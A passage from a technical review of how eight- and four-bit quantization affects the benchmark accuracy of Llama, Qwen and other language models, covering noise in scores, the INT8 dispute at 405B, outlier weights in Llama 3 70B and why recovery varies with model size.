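| GPQA | 15.4 | 14.6 | 13.6 | 19.5 | 18.9 | 20.4 |

With INT8 quantization, the MATH Level 5 score falls by 3.1 points for the 405B model and 2.2 points for the 70B model. The 405B model's drop on this benchmark is nearly two thirds of its net loss across the whole suite.

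The falls at 405B and 70B may be noise. The standard test set has about 1,300 problems at this level, so the standard error of the difference between two independent runs would be 1.9 points at 405B and 1.7 at 70B. Neither fall reaches two standard errors. FP8 gained 1.9 points on the same test at 70B, presumably by luck, which gives some idea of how much these scores vary by chance. At 8B, INT8 lost only 0.2 points.

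MMLU-Pro offers slightly firmer evidence because it has 12,032 questions. The 405B model scored 1.2 percentage points lower on it with INT8 quantization, a difference of nearly two standard errors. Comparing answers question by question could settle both cases, but Kurtić and colleagues compare only total scores.

Even a real drop in MATH Level 5 scores might not mean that a model has become worse at mathematics. Grading requires an exact match, so a correct answer in the wrong format counts as an error. The models also take the test with four worked examples in the prompt and without the long deliberation of newer reasoning models. On GSM8K, which tests easier arithmetic, INT8 lowered scores by only 0.7 points at 70B and 0.5 at 405B.

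*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reports up to four times as much degradation on 120 competition problems as on GSM8K, which is consistent with larger losses on harder problems. That figure comes from a mix of weight-only, weight-and-activation and KV-cache methods, so it can't be attributed to eight-bit activations.

Kurtić and colleagues also conclude that activations are harder to round to integers than weights, because the lowest recovery was 97.8% for INT8 and 98.0% for W4A16. They may well be right, given the outliers in activations, but a gap of 0.2 points between different tests on different models is poor support. W4A16 scores on MATH Level 5 also fell, to 24.4 at 70B and 37.6 at 405B, although the activations stayed at 16 bits. Measuring how much of the INT8 loss came from the activations would require a W8A16 version of the same models.

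### Chat, code and long inputs

Kurtić and colleagues added four tests in which the model writes its answers. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 demanding chat prompts. Another language model judges the replies, and the resulting rankings agree with human rankings 89% of the time. In HumanEval, the model writes short programs that are run against tests, and HumanEval+ adds more tests per program. In RULER, the model answers questions about inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They did not run RULER on the 405B model because it required too much compute.

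| Model | Format | Arena-Hard | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | BF16 | 25.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 | 82.8 |
| 8B | FP8 W8A8 | 26.8 | 67.3 | 61.3 | 82.8 |
| 8B | INT8 W8A8 | 27.2 | 67.1 | 60.0 | 82.8 |
| 8B | INT4 W4A16 | 24.0 | 67.1 | 59.1 | 81.1 |
| 70B | BF16 | 57.0 | 79.7 | 74.8 | 83.3 |
| 70B | FP8 W8A8 | 57.7 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 83.0 |
| 70B | INT8 W8A8 | 56.3 | 78.7 | 74.0 | 82.5 |
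| 70B | INT4 W4A16 | 57.0 | 80.5 | 74.2 | 82.2 |
| 405B | BF16 | 67.4 | 86.8 | 80.1 | – |
| 405B | FP8 W8A8 | 66.9 | 87.0 | 81.0 | – |
| 405B | INT8 W8A8 | 64.6 | 86.9 | 80.4 | – |
| 405B | INT4 W4A16 | 66.5 | 85.1 | 78.9 | – |

(The paper's main table has the 70B Arena-Hard scores for INT8 and W4A16 the other way round. The separate runs, 56.0 and 56.6 for INT8, support the lower figure.)

Eight-bit rounding did no visible harm to programming, which is good evidence against a severe buildup of errors in short generated answers. The largest eight-bit change in the table is on Arena-Hard, where INT8 lowered the 405B model's score by 2.8 points. Kurtić and colleagues note that the 95% confidence intervals overlap for all formats. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a statistically significant difference, but this one is only about 1.6 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent, which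 is not significant at the 5% level. A paired analysis might give a clearer answer in either direction.

RULER's score averages over all input lengths, so a loss confined to the longest inputs would barely lower it. The 0.8-point drop for the 70B model in INT8 could be a small loss at every length, a larger one at 128,000 tokens, or noise.

One weight-only comparison shows that leaderboard scores can miss a loss in coding ability. Kurtić and colleagues compared GPTQ with AWQ, another method of rounding weights, on the 8B model at W4A16. AWQ averaged slightly higher on the leaderboard suites, at 50.1 against 49.8. But it scored 63.0 on HumanEval, against 67.1 for GPTQ and 67.3 for the baseline, and it also trailed GPTQ on a second programming test and on Arena-Hard. Activations stayed at 16 bits throughout, so this result shows a weakness of the suites but is not evidence about activation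 rounding.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, which gives rounding errors more chances to build up. Kurtić and colleagues tested six reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series, which DeepSeek made by training Llama and Qwen models on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1. The tests were AIME 2024 (30 competition problems), MATH-500 (500 competition problems, most of them easier) and GPQA-Diamond (a hard subset of GPQA). Each model answered every question 20 times with some randomness.

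The table gives recovery averaged over the three tests, followed by AIME scores with their spreads.

| Model | FP8 W8A8 | INT8 W8A8 | INT4 W4A16 | AIME, BF16 | AIME, FP8 | AIME, INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 100.3% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 67.8 ± 7.2 | 69.2 ± 6.5 | 67.8 ± 6.4 |
| Qwen-32B | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 69.8 ± 4.9 | 68.5 ± 4.0 | 68.2 ± 5.1 |
| Qwen-14B | 101.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 66.7 ± 5.1 | 68.1 ± 5.8 | 66.3 ± 7.1 |
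| Llama-8B | 100.6% | 99.6% | 97.2% | 49.3 ± 6.4 | 50.8 ± 9.0 | 49.1 ± 6.2 |
| Qwen-7B | 99.9% | 100.7% | 98.3% | 53.2 ± 6.4 | 53.2 ± 7.5 | 55.2 ± 4.9 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 100.3% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 30.1 ± 5.3 | 29.8 ± 5.6 | 26.7 ± 6.3 |

The spreads appear to be standard deviations across the 20 runs. If so, they describe how much a single run varies, and the average of 20 runs is four or five times more precise, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. On that reading, the smallest model's fall on AIME in INT8, from 30.1 to 26.7, is nearly twice the standard error of the difference. AIME also has only 30 questions, and repeating them doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few.

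For the five larger models, INT8 recovery was between 99.4% and 100.7%, and MATH-500 scores changed by at most 0.7 points. So the INT8 loss on MATH Level 5 didn't recur on MATH-500, though most of these models already scored above 90% on it, which left little room for a difference to appear. FP8 recovery averaged 100.2% over the six models. As on the leaderboard suites, the largest drops were in W4A16 versions of small models.

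### Same scores, different words

Kurtić and colleagues also measured how closely each quantized model's replies to the Arena-Hard prompts matched the baseline's. Each model always chose its most probable next token, which removed randomness from the replies. ROUGE-1 measures how many words two texts share, and ROUGE-L measures the length of the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. BERTScore and STS use other language models to compare meaning. All four scores run from 0 to 1.

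| Model | Format | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | STS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | FP8 W8A8 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 8B | INT8 W8A8 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 8B | INT4 W4A16 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 70B | FP8 W8A8 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 70B | INT8 W8A8 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 70B | INT4 W4A16 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 405B | FP8 W8A8 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
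| 405B | INT8 W8A8 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 405B | INT4 W4A16 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Two quite different answers to one prompt can score high on similarity of meaning, and Kurtić and colleagues, who take their high scores as a sign of quality, give no baseline for unrelated answers. Word overlap is more informative here, and it shows that even FP8 changes much of the wording. Low overlap doesn't mean the reply is worse, though, because one changed token early on can change everything after it.

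The measure distinguishes formats that have almost the same accuracy. FP8 is closest to the baseline at every size. INT8 is second closest at 8B and 70B but furthest from it at 405B, where it also has the lowest Arena-Hard score.

### The dispute over INT8 at 405B

Before Kurtić and colleagues published, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) had reported a much worse result in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Quantized Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models*. On the second suite, their INT8 version of the 405B model, made with SmoothQuant, averaged 47.2, while their FP8 version averaged 56.4. They had no 16-bit score for comparison because the tests on the other models had already taken a month.

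Kurtić and colleagues replied that the loss came from poor tuning. In their own tests, FP8 and INT8 differed by 0.7 points at 405B parameters.

Lee, Park and colleagues published the final version of the study at IJCAI 2025 under a new title, *Exploring the Trade-Offs*. They kept the INT8 result, and the gap grew from 9.2 points to 10.9 only because they now rescaled the scores as Hugging Face does. They also added a 16-bit row for the 405B model, although they still write that they didn't measure it. That row is a little suspect, since its MMLU score is almost two points below those of FP8 and both W4A16 versions, but the comparison of INT8 with FP8 doesn't depend on it.

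| Second-suite test, 405B | 16-bit, Lee | FP8, Lee | INT8, Lee | INT8, Kurtić |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 60.0 | 59.7 | 18.2 | 58.4 |
| BBH | 66.8 | 65.2 | 54.5 | 66.7 |
| GPQA | 26.3 | 27.4 | 16.7 | 20.4 |
| IFEval | 76.2 | 72.4 | 70.3 | 86.9 |
| MATH Level 5 | 37.1 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 35.8 |
| MuSR | 19.9 | 17.8 | 18.6 | 19.2 |
| Average | 47.7 | 46.4 | 35.6 | 47.9 |

The INT8 model lost more than two thirds of its score on MMLU-Pro, yet it solved competition problems almost as well as the FP8 version. On the first suite, it lost 10.7 points on MMLU and only 2.1 on GSM8K. This pattern is strange because one would expect general damage from rounding to affect long written solutions at least as much as multiple-choice questions, and neither group explains why it didn't.

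Lee and colleagues suggest that SmoothQuant was designed for models of up to 175 billion weights and can't handle the larger activations at 405B. They may be right about SmoothQuant, but Kurtić and colleagues got good results at 405B without it, using per-token scales alone, so the activations themselves can't be too large for INT8. The two groups may also have used different calibration text. Kurtić and colleagues found that random tokens were not good enough for large models. Lee and colleagues used random tokens for their 8B INT8 model and don't list what they used at 405B. Because the two studies differed in several ways, comparing them doesn't show which difference caused Lee and colleagues' worse result.

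The two studies otherwise agree. Lee and colleagues also tested INT8 at four smaller sizes, from 1B to 70B, and its average on the second suite was at most 0.54 points below the 16-bit model's. FP8's average was at most 0.69 points below at those sizes and was 1.3 points below at 405B.

Another of their results shows how easily a faulty recipe can be mistaken for an effect of rounding. At 70B they also tested a W8A16 version, which should be the safest because it has eight-bit weights and leaves activations at 16 bits. It averaged 36.9 on the second suite, compared with 40.3 for INT8 W8A8 and 40.6 for the 16-bit model. Its GPQA score fell from 16.5 to 2.8 and its IFEval score from 75.5 to 66.7, while the other four tests hardly changed. Activation rounding can't explain these losses, because W8A16 doesn't round activations. A problem with the weights, the calibration or the test software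 seems much more likely.

Lee and colleagues used a single fixed scale for each activation matrix, the crudest option, whereas Kurtić and colleagues computed a scale for every token. FP8 did well in both studies, so it works even with crude scaling, as its wide range would suggest. INT8 needs more careful scaling. An operator can't tell from the W8A8 label whether a downloaded INT8 model resembles the version that lost less than a point or the one that lost twelve.

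Lee and colleagues also report that quantization hurts coding and science answers in conversation. Those tests covered only W4A16 versions, which keep activations at 16 bits, so they are not evidence about activation quantization.

### Other model families

Kurtić and colleagues used a single family for their main study, and their results might not carry over to others.

Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't*, collected published scores for open models of 9 to 20 billion weights, mostly from the pages where companies post their quantized versions. The W8A8 results, as changes in points from BF16, are these:

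| Model | Format | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (Tencent) | FP8, static | −0.33 | +1.06 |
| Qwen3-14B (Tencent) | FP8, dynamic | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3-14B (Tencent) | INT8, dynamic | −0.77 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3-14B (Red Hat) | FP8, dynamic | −0.34 | −1.44 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | INT8 | −0.12 | +1.97 |
| Gemma 3 12B | FP8, dynamic | −0.35 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | INT8 | −0.50 | −0.38 |
| Phi-4 | FP8, dynamic | 0.00 | +0.60 |
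| Phi-4 | INT8 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Mistral NeMo | FP8, static | +0.15 | −1.44 |

None of the MMLU changes exceeds 0.77 points. The average is −0.14 for FP8 and −0.33 for INT8, the same order as at the larger Llama sizes. No publisher gave standard errors, so Kadvani and colleagues worked them out from the usual formula for a score $p$ on $n$ questions:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

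The standard error is 0.34 to 0.39 points for a single MMLU run, 0.8 to 1.3 for GSM8K and 3.9 for HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. Almost every W8A8 change in the table could therefore be noise. The largest changes, for Qwen3-14B in INT8, are about twice the standard error of a single run, and less than twice the standard error of the difference between two runs.

Test settings can change a benchmark score far more than eight-bit rounding does. Tencent's and Red Hat's BF16 scores for Qwen3-14B on GSM8K differ by 20.8 points, so comparing a quantized model's score from one source with a baseline score from the other would be meaningless.

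The collection also includes one model with four-bit activations, Qwen3-14B in NVFP4 W4A4. It lost 1.63 points on MMLU, more than three standard errors of the difference, and 0.45 on GSM8K.

Red Hat published most of these scores, and Kurtić and colleagues work there, so the scores are only a partly independent check. Tencent's figures are independent and include the least favourable INT8 result.

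*Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) covers the family of small-block formats that includes MXFP4. It classifies a loss of up to 1% as "lossless", 1 to 3% as "fair" and anything above that as "risky". By this standard, W8A8 in the eight-bit floating-point version is generally safe, and noticeable losses begin at W4A8 with plain rounding. The 70B INT8 result of Kurtić and colleagues would be "lossless" on their first suite and "fair" on their second, so the label depends on the choice of test.

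Two Qwen3 models provide the clearest comparison because *Sable* (2026) reports both benchmark scores and paired statistics for them. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. INT8 here means W8A8 with SmoothQuant. Agreement is the share of positions in a text where the quantized model and the BF16 model had the same most probable next token.

| Model | Format | MMLU | GSM8K | Perplexity | Agreement |
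|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | BF16 | 81.8% | 93.9% | 7.444 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | FP8 | 81.9% | 94.3% | 7.480 | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | INT8 | 81.8% | 94.2% | 7.572 | 92.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | BF16 | 79.6% | 92.7% | 8.455 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | FP8 | 79.3% | 92.2% | 8.484 | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | INT8 | 79.5% | 92.1% | 8.425 | 95.5% |

On Qwen3-32B, neither benchmark shows any loss from INT8, but perplexity rose by 1.7%. The paired 95% interval is 1.6 to 1.9%, so the rise is not noise. An unpaired comparison would have missed it, because the uncertainty on each perplexity is about ±0.35, nearly three times the size of the effect. FP8 raised perplexity by 0.4 to 0.6%. On the mixture-of-experts model, INT8 had no detectable effect on perplexity, with a paired interval of −0.5 to 0.2%.

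INT8 also changed the most probable next token at 7.6% of positions in Qwen3-32B, but the share of tokens the model predicted correctly fell only from 56.3% to 56.0%.

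## Why recovery differs with model size

A larger model may tolerate rounding errors better, which would help recovery, but it may also have larger outliers, which would make those errors bigger. Kurtić and colleagues' INT8 results fit neither expectation, since the 70B Llama lost more on the harder suite than both the 8B and the 405B. Comparisons across other models suggest that size explains little of the difference in recovery at W8A8, where training matters more, but explains more of it at four bits.

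### The failure at 6.7 billion weights

The belief that INT8 breaks large models dates from 2022, when Dettmers and colleagues rounded the weights and activations of five models of increasing size. The table gives each model's perplexity on web text. All the INT8 rows are W8A8 (8-bit weights and 8-bit activations).

| Method | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
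| INT8, one scale per matrix | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| INT8, one scale per token | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| INT8, one scale per token, shifted range | 25.72 | 15.94 | 14.36 | 13.38 | 13.47 |

With per-token scales, rounding raised perplexity by 40% in the smallest model, 4% at 2.7B, 6% at 6.7B and 32% at 13B. After rounding, the 13B model predicted text worse than the 6.7B model. In Meta's largest OPT models, the same kind of rounding reduced accuracy on four benchmarks to the level of guessing.

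The last row suggests that the 40% loss in the smallest model came mostly from how the INT8 range was set, not from small models tolerating noise badly. Ordinary INT8 rounding centres its range on zero. Most outlier channels are either always positive or always negative, so they leave much of a centred range empty. The shifted version avoids this by mapping the lowest value to −127 and the highest to 127. This change alone removed nearly all the loss at 125M, but an 8% loss remained at 13B.

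Dettmers and colleagues found that outliers spread abruptly between models with 6 billion and 6.7 billion weights. The share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of tokens affected rose from 35% to 75%. However, the 6B model was GPT-J, which came from a different developer than the 6.7B model, so differences in training may have contributed to the jump.

The jump also disappears when the models are ordered by perplexity instead of size. Outliers then spread gradually as perplexity falls, and the number of outlier channels rises with every improvement in perplexity, but not with every increase in size. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that size was probably only one of several causes, along with the amount and quality of the training data. Later accounts of a threshold at 6.7B parameters often leave this out.

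### Same size, different training

In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) directly tested the role of training. They trained 6B models with the same architecture but different training settings, then rounded weights and activations to INT8 with per-token activation scales.

One setting was weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. With a weak penalty of 0.001, INT8 lowered the model's average score on eight tasks by 1.36%. With a penalty of 0.1, the drop was 0.09%. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training update, also made the drop smaller. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training, made it larger.

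The 16-bit format used in training mattered too. BF16 has eight bits for the exponent, while the older FP16 has five and so covers a much narrower range. Models trained in FP16 lost more from INT8 rounding, up to 1.73% in the case Ahmadian and colleagues quote. In one layer they examined, the activation rounding error was 6.9 times as large in the FP16 model as in the BF16 model. The weights that followed could also amplify an error up to four times as much in the FP16 model as in the BF16 model.

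Ahmadian and colleagues then used the best settings to train models of up to 52 billion weights. In different places, the paper gives the 52B model's average change under INT8 as a 0.24% loss, a 0.26% loss and a 0.08% gain, all tiny. On three of the tasks, the model lost 0.01%, compared with about 42% for OPT-66B. A model with over 50 billion weights can therefore lose very little task performance under plain INT8.

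It is less clear that these settings explain what went wrong with OPT, and something else about OPT may have contributed. None of the losses quoted for the 6B variants comes close to 42%. Ahmadian and colleagues stopped training those variants after 75,000 steps and found that the damage from rounding grows as training continues, so full training might have produced larger differences. They also found no clear relation between a model's sensitivity and its number of outlier channels, counted as Dettmers and colleagues did.

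Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024) compared models of roughly the same size from different developers in *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*. They applied plain INT8 W8A8, with a scale for each token and no smoothing, to OPT-6.7B, three generations of Llama with 7 or 8 billion weights, Mistral 7B, and the larger Command-R 35B. Only OPT-6.7B got noticeably worse on perplexity and on three multiple-choice benchmarks. It also had the highest peak activations of the six models. Peak activations fell with each generation of Llama and were lowest in Mistral 7B.

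Paglieri and colleagues suspect that FP16 training caused the trouble in OPT-6.7B, because OPT was trained in FP16 and the other models in BF16. Comparing the six models can't confirm this, because they also differ in data, architecture and date. But size wasn't the cause, since four newer models of about the same size had no such trouble.

### A result that seems to contradict this

An experiment in *QuBLAST* (Wickramasinghe, Muthuvelan and colleagues, 2026) appears to show the opposite. It simulated W8A8 with and without a step that scales down large activations in each channel, much as SmoothQuant does. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.

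| Model | 16-bit | W8A8, scaled | W8A8, unscaled | W4A4, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.60 | 8.51 | 1,372,634 | 11,901,094 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.50 | 5.60 | 608,566 | 601,641 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.69 | 4.73 | 24,423 | 21,098 |
| Falcon H1R 7B | 9.76 | 9.60 | 723 | 4,748 |

Guessing at random among all the tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 128,000, and the unscaled W8A8 version of Llama-3-8B had a perplexity almost five times as high. Yet Paglieri and colleagues found that unscaled W8A8 did almost no damage to the same model or to Mistral 7B.

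A difference in how activations share scales could explain the conflict. Paglieri and colleagues gave each token its own scale, but Wickramasinghe and colleagues don't specify theirs. If they used one scale for a whole matrix, a single massive activation could make nearly everything else round to zero. Llama and Mistral were no worse at four bits than at eight, which would fit this explanation because eight-bit rounding would already have removed almost all the information.

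But a shared scale did far less harm in the older models. At 13B, Dettmers and colleagues got a perplexity of 19.08 with one scale per matrix and 16.48 with one per token, a difference far smaller than a factor of 100,000. The unscaled version of the experiment may also have had a fault.

Either way, the result can't hold for unscaled INT8 in general, because Kurtić and colleagues also made their INT8 version of Llama-3.1-8B without SmoothQuant, using per-token scales, and it matched the baseline. The QuBLAST experiment also can't isolate the effect of size, since all four models have 7 or 8 billion weights. Falcon H1R did least badly, and Wickramasinghe and colleagues think its architecture, which replaces some of the attention with another mechanism, produces smoother activations. This is plausible, but they tested only one such model.

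### Llama 3 at 70B

The 70B versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 are an exception to the good record of newer models. Qin (2024), in *The Uniqueness of LLaMA3-70B Series with Per-Channel Quantization*, tested plain INT8 W8A8 on models of 1 to 123 billion weights, including Qwen2-72B, Falcon-40B and Mistral's 123B model. Most lost less than 1% of their accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, but LLaMA3-70B fell from about 73% at 16 bits to 45.4%.

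Qin found that accuracy already collapsed at W8A16, which quantizes the weights to 8 bits but keeps the activations at 16. The collapse therefore comes from quantizing the weights rather than from activation outliers.

In the first block of LLaMA3-70B, one weight matrix contains a value of 93. The largest value in the same matrix is 0.05 in LLaMA3-8B and 0.07 in LLaMA2-70B. In a column with a weight of 93, the INT8 step is 93/127, or 0.73, so every weight with a magnitude below 0.37 rounds to zero. With that step, every weight in the LLaMA3-8B matrix would round to zero.

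The position of the huge weights also makes the damage worse. They all multiply the same few input channels, so they run across the matrix and degrade many columns at once. Outlier channels cause the same problem in activations.

Only 15 of the model's 560 weight matrices, in blocks 0, 1 and 3, needed special treatment. Qin divided their columns into groups of 1,024 weights, each with its own scale. Accuracy rose from 45.4% to 73.4%, about the level of the 16-bit model, with all weights and activations still in INT8.

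Qin's other remedy is essentially SmoothQuant with its parameter $\alpha$ set to 0.5, which makes the largest weight and the largest activation in each channel equal. Where the weights are the larger of the two, it shrinks them and enlarges the activations, the reverse of SmoothQuant's usual effect. In one matrix of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, weights above 60 fell below 2. Since both maxima end up at the geometric mean of the original two, those large weights must have been multiplying activations not much above 0.07.

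The same weights probably explain why Kurtić and colleagues needed SmoothQuant only for their 70B model. They also help explain why FP8 caused no problems in that model. In a column whose largest weight is 93, FP8 rounds a weight to zero only if it is smaller than about 0.0002 in magnitude.

How these weights arose is unknown. Size alone can't explain them, because Llama-3.1-405B has no weight above 0.98, although Qin only inspected that model's weights and didn't test its accuracy. Architecture alone can't explain them either, because LLaMA2-70B has a similar design and normal weights. Meta also describes its training of the 8B, 70B and 405B models as similar. Versions of LLaMA3-70B that other developers trained further kept the problem, as expected, since such training changes the weights only slightly.

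### Do larger models tolerate noise better?

Studies of weight-only quantization give the clearest evidence that larger models tolerate rounding better. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 76 weight-only versions of ten models on 11 benchmarks. The table shows how much of its above-chance score each Qwen3 model kept with GPTQ.

| Format | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
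|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W8A16 | 100.7% | 100.8% | 100.1% | 100.2% | 100.1% |
| W4A16 | 70.8% | 80.7% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| W3A16 | 30.6% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| W2A16 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 8.4% |

At eight bits, no model lost anything. Size made a large difference at three and four bits, and at two bits every model failed. Larger models therefore do better only when the rounding is coarse enough to do damage but not so coarse that every model fails.

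Recovery also depends on the task. At W3A16, the 0.6B model kept 55% of its score on commonsense questions but only 16% on knowledge and 21% on reasoning. The 14B model kept 94%, 84% and 86%, respectively. An average over mostly commonsense benchmarks would greatly overstate how much of its ability the small model kept.

Zhou and colleagues traced the difference to how errors travel through the layers. They describe it approximately as

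$$R_{l+1} \approx G_l R_l + Q_l.$$

Here $R_l$ is the error that reaches layer $l$, relative to the size of the correct values, and $Q_l$ is the new error that the layer adds. The gain $G_l$ is the factor by which the layer multiplies the error it receives. If the gain is 1.1 in each of 20 layers, an early error grows almost sevenfold. In the smaller Qwen3 models, the middle layers kept amplifying the error, while in the larger ones they mostly passed it on unchanged or reduced it slightly. The larger models also added less new error in most layers.

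Large models don't always have this tolerance, though. Ahmadian and colleagues cite a test of BLOOM, an open model family from 2022, in which the 176B model lost 29.5% of its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage after simple INT4 rounding of its weights. The 7B model lost 18.7%. Their own 52B model lost 8.6% under the same rounding.

In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to NVFP4, and did the same to an untrained copy with random weights. The rounding changed the weights by nearly the same proportion in both, but by the last layer, the error relative to the correct values was 6.7 times as large in the random copy. Size alone therefore doesn't make a model robust to rounding, and much of the robustness comes from training.

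Their explanation is that a trained layer tends to correct the errors it receives. Each layer adds a new error $\Delta u_l$ to the inherited error $\Delta h_{l-1}$. The size of the combined error is given by

$$\|\Delta h_l\|^2 = \|\Delta h_{l-1}\|^2 + \|\Delta u_l\|^2 + 2\langle \Delta h_{l-1}, \Delta u_l\rangle.$$

The last term is negative when the new error points against the old one. Suppose the inherited error has length 3 and the new one length 2. If they are at right angles, the combined error has length 3.6. If the angle between them is 120 degrees, it has length 2.6, so the layer has reduced the total error despite adding its own. In the trained model, this opposition cancelled half of the error added over the first 48 of its 64 layers, compared with almost none in the random copy. When Chen, Beyer and colleagues removed the opposition from layers 17 to 48, the final relative error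 almost tripled.

This mechanism should work for activation rounding too, because nearly all of the cancellation came from how a layer responds to errors in its input, whatever their origin. Chen, Beyer and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B with four-bit activations alone and with W4A4, and the errors opposed each other in most layers in both cases. But these tests used NVFP4, whose small blocks limit the damage from outliers, so they don't show that a model could correct the larger errors that outliers cause in plain INT8 or INT4.

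They also left out about 0.28% of token positions, where the correction failed and the error became extreme. A thousand-token reply would contain about three of these. Only some of these failures changed the output. In the study, models predicted each token from the correct preceding text, so the results can't show how often such a failure would derail a long reply.

Width could give larger models a further advantage at the output. A model scores each possible next token by comparing the direction of the final hidden state with a stored vector for that token. In Qwen3-32B, rounding turned the hidden state by about 12.5 degrees, but the angle to a typical token's vector changed by only 0.16 degrees, because most of the turn was in directions that don't affect that particular score. If the direction of the turn is random, the change in angle is smaller than the turn by a factor of about

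$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi d}{2}},$$

where $d$ is the number of channels. The factor is 90 for the 5,120 channels of Qwen3-32B and would be 40 for a model with 1,024. The benefit for the scores may be much smaller than this suggests, however. In wider models the hidden state tends to be closer to a right angle with most token vectors, and near a right angle, the same small change alters a score by a larger proportion.

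### Activation error shrinks more slowly than weight error

Results from weight-only quantization probably overstate how much size helps when activations are also at four bits. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) estimates weight and activation error separately in W4A4 models quantized during training, and finds that weight error falls faster as models grow. Activations therefore account for a larger share of the error in larger models.

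Activation error was larger than weight error at every group size and every ratio of training text to model size in the study. It was also much more sensitive to how many numbers share a scale, which the paper attributes to outliers. But weight error rose faster with the amount of training text, so a small model trained on a very large amount of text may have particular trouble with four-bit weights. This is easy to mistake for an effect of size alone.

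These are estimates, because when a model adapts to both kinds of rounding at once, the loss from each can't be observed separately. They also may not apply to models rounded after training, where Egiazarian and colleagues found that weights and activations contributed about equally. Still, the scaling law gives a concrete reason to heed Zhou and colleagues' warning against applying their weight-only figures to activation quantization.

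### How much of the difference is due to size

Some apparent size effects come from the way researchers calculate recovery. Suppose a small model scores 30% on a four-choice test and a large one 80%, and quantization halves each model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing. Their scores fall to 27.5% and 52.5%. Raw recovery, the new score divided by the old one, is then 92% for the small model and 66% for the large one, although both lost the same proportion of their margin over guessing. Raw recovery can therefore make small models look more robust than they are.

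This could affect the results of Ahmadian and colleagues, who calculated losses from raw scores. They saw very little damage in their 410M models, so they moved to 6B. But a 410M model scores close to chance on some of their tasks, so its scores may have had little room to fall.

Subtracting the guessing score removes this bias but, as with GPQA, makes recovery noisier for models that score near chance. Random variation is therefore a likely reason why the two smallest Qwen3 models appear to gain from W8A16. It is much less likely to explain the W4A16 results, where the small models lose 20 to 30% and recovery rises with every increase in size.

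At W8A8, recovery differs much more between models of similar size than between sizes within a family that quantizes well. OPT-66B lost about 42%, while a 52B model with better training lost almost nothing, and LLaMA3-70B collapsed while Qwen2-72B didn't. This evidence suggests that size explains little of the variation in W8A8 recovery among current models, provided that each token has its own scale. Training explains more, but it doesn't let anyone predict which model will be the next exception, since nothing in Meta's description of Llama 3 suggested that the 70B model would be one.

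Larger size probably helps at W4A4, though less than the weight-only results suggest. None of these studies rounds only the activations in a family of models trained the same way, from about 1 billion to several hundred billion weights, so larger models could still lose slightly more or slightly less than smaller ones from eight-bit activations.

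## Question-by-question comparisons: changed answers and tests of significance

Total scores couldn't show whether several small INT8 losses were real, because two separate runs can easily differ by that much by chance. Comparing the original and quantized models' answers to each question is more sensitive, and it also picks up changes that cancel out in the score. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues argued in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) that such changes are a sign of damage that accuracy misses. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon replied in 2026 that many of them are harmless noise, and that researchers should test whether a quantized model loses more right answers than it gains.

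### How many answers change

Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft Research quantized chat versions of Llama 2 (7B, 13B and 70B) and Yi (6B and 34B) and ran them on seven benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC. They counted a changed answer as a flip only if it went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Also counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the number of flips on MMLU by 43%.

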